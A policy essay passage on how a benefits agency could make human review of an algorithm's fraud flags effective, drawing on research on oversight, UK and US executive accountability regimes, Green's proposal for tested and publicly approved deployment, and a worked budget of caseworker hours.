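There is also little evidence for the existing rule. In 2022, Green listed written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the practices that researchers still needed to evaluate. There was more evidence for asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice, which improved their results in experiments.

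### Sending selected cases up

Senior approval makes more sense for decisions that could do serious harm, such as stopping a household's only income. The agency currently does the reverse, requiring senior approval only when a caseworker wants to keep paying.

The team leader has 120 hours a month, enough for 600 checks of 12 minutes each. If 700 cases arrive every month, the backlog grows by 100 a month, and after six months a new case waits about a month. The team leader could avoid the backlog by spending less time on each case, but at 2,400 cases a month that would leave three minutes for each. Senior approval can therefore delay cases or become a formality, depending on whether the team leader keeps the 12-minute check or shortens it.

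The agency can avoid both by choosing escalation criteria that fewer than 600 cases meet. The team leader would still need to open the wage records, ideally before reading the caseworker's conclusion. There is little evidence that rank alone helps anyone spot a wrong flag.

### Redesigning the job

A reviewer with enough time and authority may still do poorly if the work is dull or its purpose is unclear. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops on this problem with 12 people who had grading experience, six in computer science and six in psychology. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds an answer. They then discussed the experience and made paper models of a better interface.

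Most participants started by regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant instead focused on preventing students from failing because of an AI error, and had a more positive experience than the rest.

Faas and colleagues interpreted the results using SMART, a model from organizational psychology. It describes good work as stimulating, possible to master, autonomous, social and tolerable in its demands. Several of their findings would apply to the benefits agency:

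- *Variety:* participants found it boring to recheck easy answers and preferred ambiguous or unusual ones. Caseworkers could likewise handle a mixture of flags.
- *Autonomy:* participants wanted to choose which answers to check, but this freedom was frustrating when they did not know whether their job was to grade or to oversee. The agency would have to define the job first.
- *Feedback:* Faas and colleagues suggest showing overseers how many AI errors they have found or how many students passed because of them. Caseworkers could learn which of their decisions someone later reversed.

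Two groups removed the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade and kept only one for finishing the whole task, so that they wouldn't slip back into grading. This design may suit an overseer looking for patterns, but at the benefits agency it would make agreement effortless.

Letting reviewers choose what to check can also lead them away from the errors. Some participants considered focusing on the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. The agency could let caseworkers choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random.

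Faas and colleagues did not test whether any of these designs helped people find more errors or made them more satisfied over time. The participants were new to overseeing AI grading and did it only briefly. Better design might keep a caseworker attentive, but it can't give them enough time if they have three minutes for a review that takes twelve.

### Holding the director to conditions

The director cannot review 12,000 flags but could be responsible for the conditions in which others review them. The agency might require the director to give caseworkers at least 12 minutes to review each flag, and to keep the wrongful stops found in random checks below a set limit. If the agency missed either target, the director would have to suspend the system or reduce the number of flags.

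Britain has a broader version of this for financial firms, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016. A parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business it covers. Managers may delegate, but this duty still applies when they do. Firms must also certify every year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs.

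The regime seems to have changed some behaviour. In a survey for the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms reported meaningful improvements. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than 10 percent of about 1,500 financial institutions. A bigger problem is that the authority was asking firms it regulates whether its rules worked, and it advised caution for this reason.

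A separate survey of bank employees is more convincing. The share who believed their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. But the survey covered a wider range of employees by 2019, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

Disciplinary records show less sign of change. In about four and a half years, the authority received only 16 notifications of misconduct by senior managers, who held about 7,850 roles. The low number could mean the managers behaved well or firms were reluctant to report them. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the data did not confirm that the regime had added to those cuts.

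In October 2026, British regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people while keeping senior managers' duties (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects the whole package to cut firms' annual compliance costs by about 53 percent, but it acknowledges that less oversight could increase risk. It may also be unclear what counts as reasonable steps when a firm uses AI. The lawyer David Rundle complained that the FCA's recent findings on good practice with AI did little to clarify its expectations (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

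### When accountability produces signatures

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, created a similar duty in the United States by requiring chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' results personally. Many companies responded by having lower-level employees sign their own certifications, which Compliance Week pointed out the law does not require.

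These "sub-certifications" can help an executive find out what is happening in a large company. But FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warned that responsibility might then rest with someone other than the executive, or that nobody would know who was responsible. Lowe, Pope and Samuels, in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, raised the concern that the process may make employees less inclined to report fraud.

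Compliance may even have protected some chief executives. *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) studied companies that had to correct their published earnings. Section 404 of the Act requires outside experts to review a company's internal controls, but companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares were exempt. That cut-off was largely arbitrary, so companies on either side of it were otherwise similar.

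After the Act, companies subject to Section 404 became 26 percent less likely to replace their chief executive within a year of announcing a correction, while exempt companies became 45 percent more likely to do so. Pozner and colleagues argue that the stricter rules made the companies subject to them look trustworthy, while exempt companies had to prove they were serious by replacing someone prominent. They found no such effect for chief financial officers, who are more directly responsible for the accounts.

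A more innocent explanation may be that reviews of internal controls brought more minor mistakes to light, for which nobody deserved to lose their job. The study also measures who left after a correction, not whether accounts became more accurate. The law professor Cunningham (2025) told Congress that the Act had been an effective response to the scandals but now "too often prioritizes process over performance".

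The benefits agency's director might likewise ask caseworkers to sign a monthly statement that they had reviewed every flag properly. This would give the director some protection without giving the caseworkers more time. Figures on staff hours, flags and errors found in random checks would be more useful, especially if someone outside the director's office collected them.

The proposal also depends on the director's power to suspend the system. If a ministry fixed the number of caseworkers and required the system to keep running, the director would be a moral crumple zone. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue more generally that responsibility disappears because of how people design technology and institutions, not as an inevitable result of AI.

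### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green would put the main safeguard before the first flag. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human oversight policies expect people to correct an algorithm's errors and to take account of individual circumstances.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably, even with training or explanations of the algorithm's output.
3. The policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use.
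4. They also shift blame from the leaders and vendors who chose the system to the frontline staff who operate it.
5. An agency should therefore have to show, with evidence, that the algorithm is suitable and that any human oversight works.
6. The public or a democratically accountable body should approve that justification before the agency uses the algorithm.

The shift in blame occurred, for example, after Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators could have done better, but they had not chosen to use such an error-prone system.

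Green argues that some uses of algorithms, such as police facial recognition, should be banned no matter how accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, Green argues that the algorithm's role should depend on how far it can be trusted and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit | Only people |
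| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit |

Staff at the benefits agency need little discretion to check whether someone's recorded wages exceeded a limit, but they need more to decide whether to stop that person's payment a week before the rent is due.

Before an agency has its staff work with an algorithm, Green wants experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would continue to monitor the staff and the algorithm afterwards. For public approval, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the City Council's consent before using surveillance technology. This is a precedent only for the approval stage of the proposal. In 2022, Green found no policy that required agencies to test how well people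 and an algorithm worked together before using the algorithm.

The best reply is that some errors appear only in individual cases. Tests on past claims might show that the system handles irregular earnings badly, but they cannot show that the care assistant's employer has just paid her two months' wages at once. Problems can also start after approval, as they did in Allegheny County.

Green can accept much of this, because the proposal keeps human judgment for decisions that need it and does not call for algorithms to run alone. The evidence from Allegheny and trained radiologists suggests that the second premise is too pessimistic about some reviewers who have expertise and outside information. But the argument for testing first depends only on the weaker, well-supported claim that nobody can assume oversight will work.

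Public approval is a less certain safeguard. Voters may not object to a system that mistreats an unpopular group, and benefit claimants are often unpopular. A council could approve the agency's system despite evidence that it wrongly stopped many payments.

### What a fixed budget allows

The benefits agency could combine parts of these proposals without hiring anyone. Suppose, as before, that a 12-minute check always reveals any error, and that 900 of the 1,200 wrong flags are among the 3,000 flags for people with irregular earnings. Recording a reason takes one more minute, whatever the decision.

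Caseworkers could spend 585 hours fully checking 2,400 flags for people with irregular earnings and 300 chosen at random from the rest. They would use the remaining 15 hours, three per caseworker each month, to study the outcomes of earlier decisions. Caseworkers would decide alone in most cases. The team leader would spend 60 hours checking 300 of their decisions, both agreements and overrides, and 60 hours approving the 300 most serious stops.

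On these assumptions, the caseworkers would catch about 730 wrong flags a month, compared with 240 if they spent three minutes on each flag. The care assistant would have a four in five chance of a proper check.

| Arrangement | Caseworker hours (600 available) | Team leader hours (120 available) | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of all 12,000 flags, with no senior approval | 2,600 | 0 | No |
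| Full check of 2,700 flags, with senior sampling and approval of 300 serious stops | 600 | 120 | Yes |
| Full check of 2,700 flags, with senior approval of every override | 661 | 146 | No |
| Full check of 2,700 flags, with senior approval of every stop | 600 | 394 | No |

The team leader has time to examine serious stops only because caseworkers no longer need approval for every override.

The affordable plan still leaves 9,300 flags unchecked. If they take effect anyway, about 470 people wrongly lose money. If the agency instead continues those payments, it delays action on about 8,830 real overpayments.

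The choice also affects which flags to check first. If unchecked flags stop payments, checking people with irregular earnings prevents the most harm. If unchecked flags have no effect, the agency would find more overpayments by checking the other claims, confirming about 2,610 from 2,700 checks, compared with 1,890 among people with irregular earnings.

The hours in this plan are simple arithmetic, but the 730 errors depend on invented catch rates. The agency could test those rates before changing anyone's payments by giving caseworkers 400 old claims whose correct outcomes it now knows, half with the system's recommendation and half without. At 12 minutes a claim, this one-time test would take 80 hours. If caseworkers caught only half of the wrong flags they checked, the plan would stop about 365 errors a month instead of 730.
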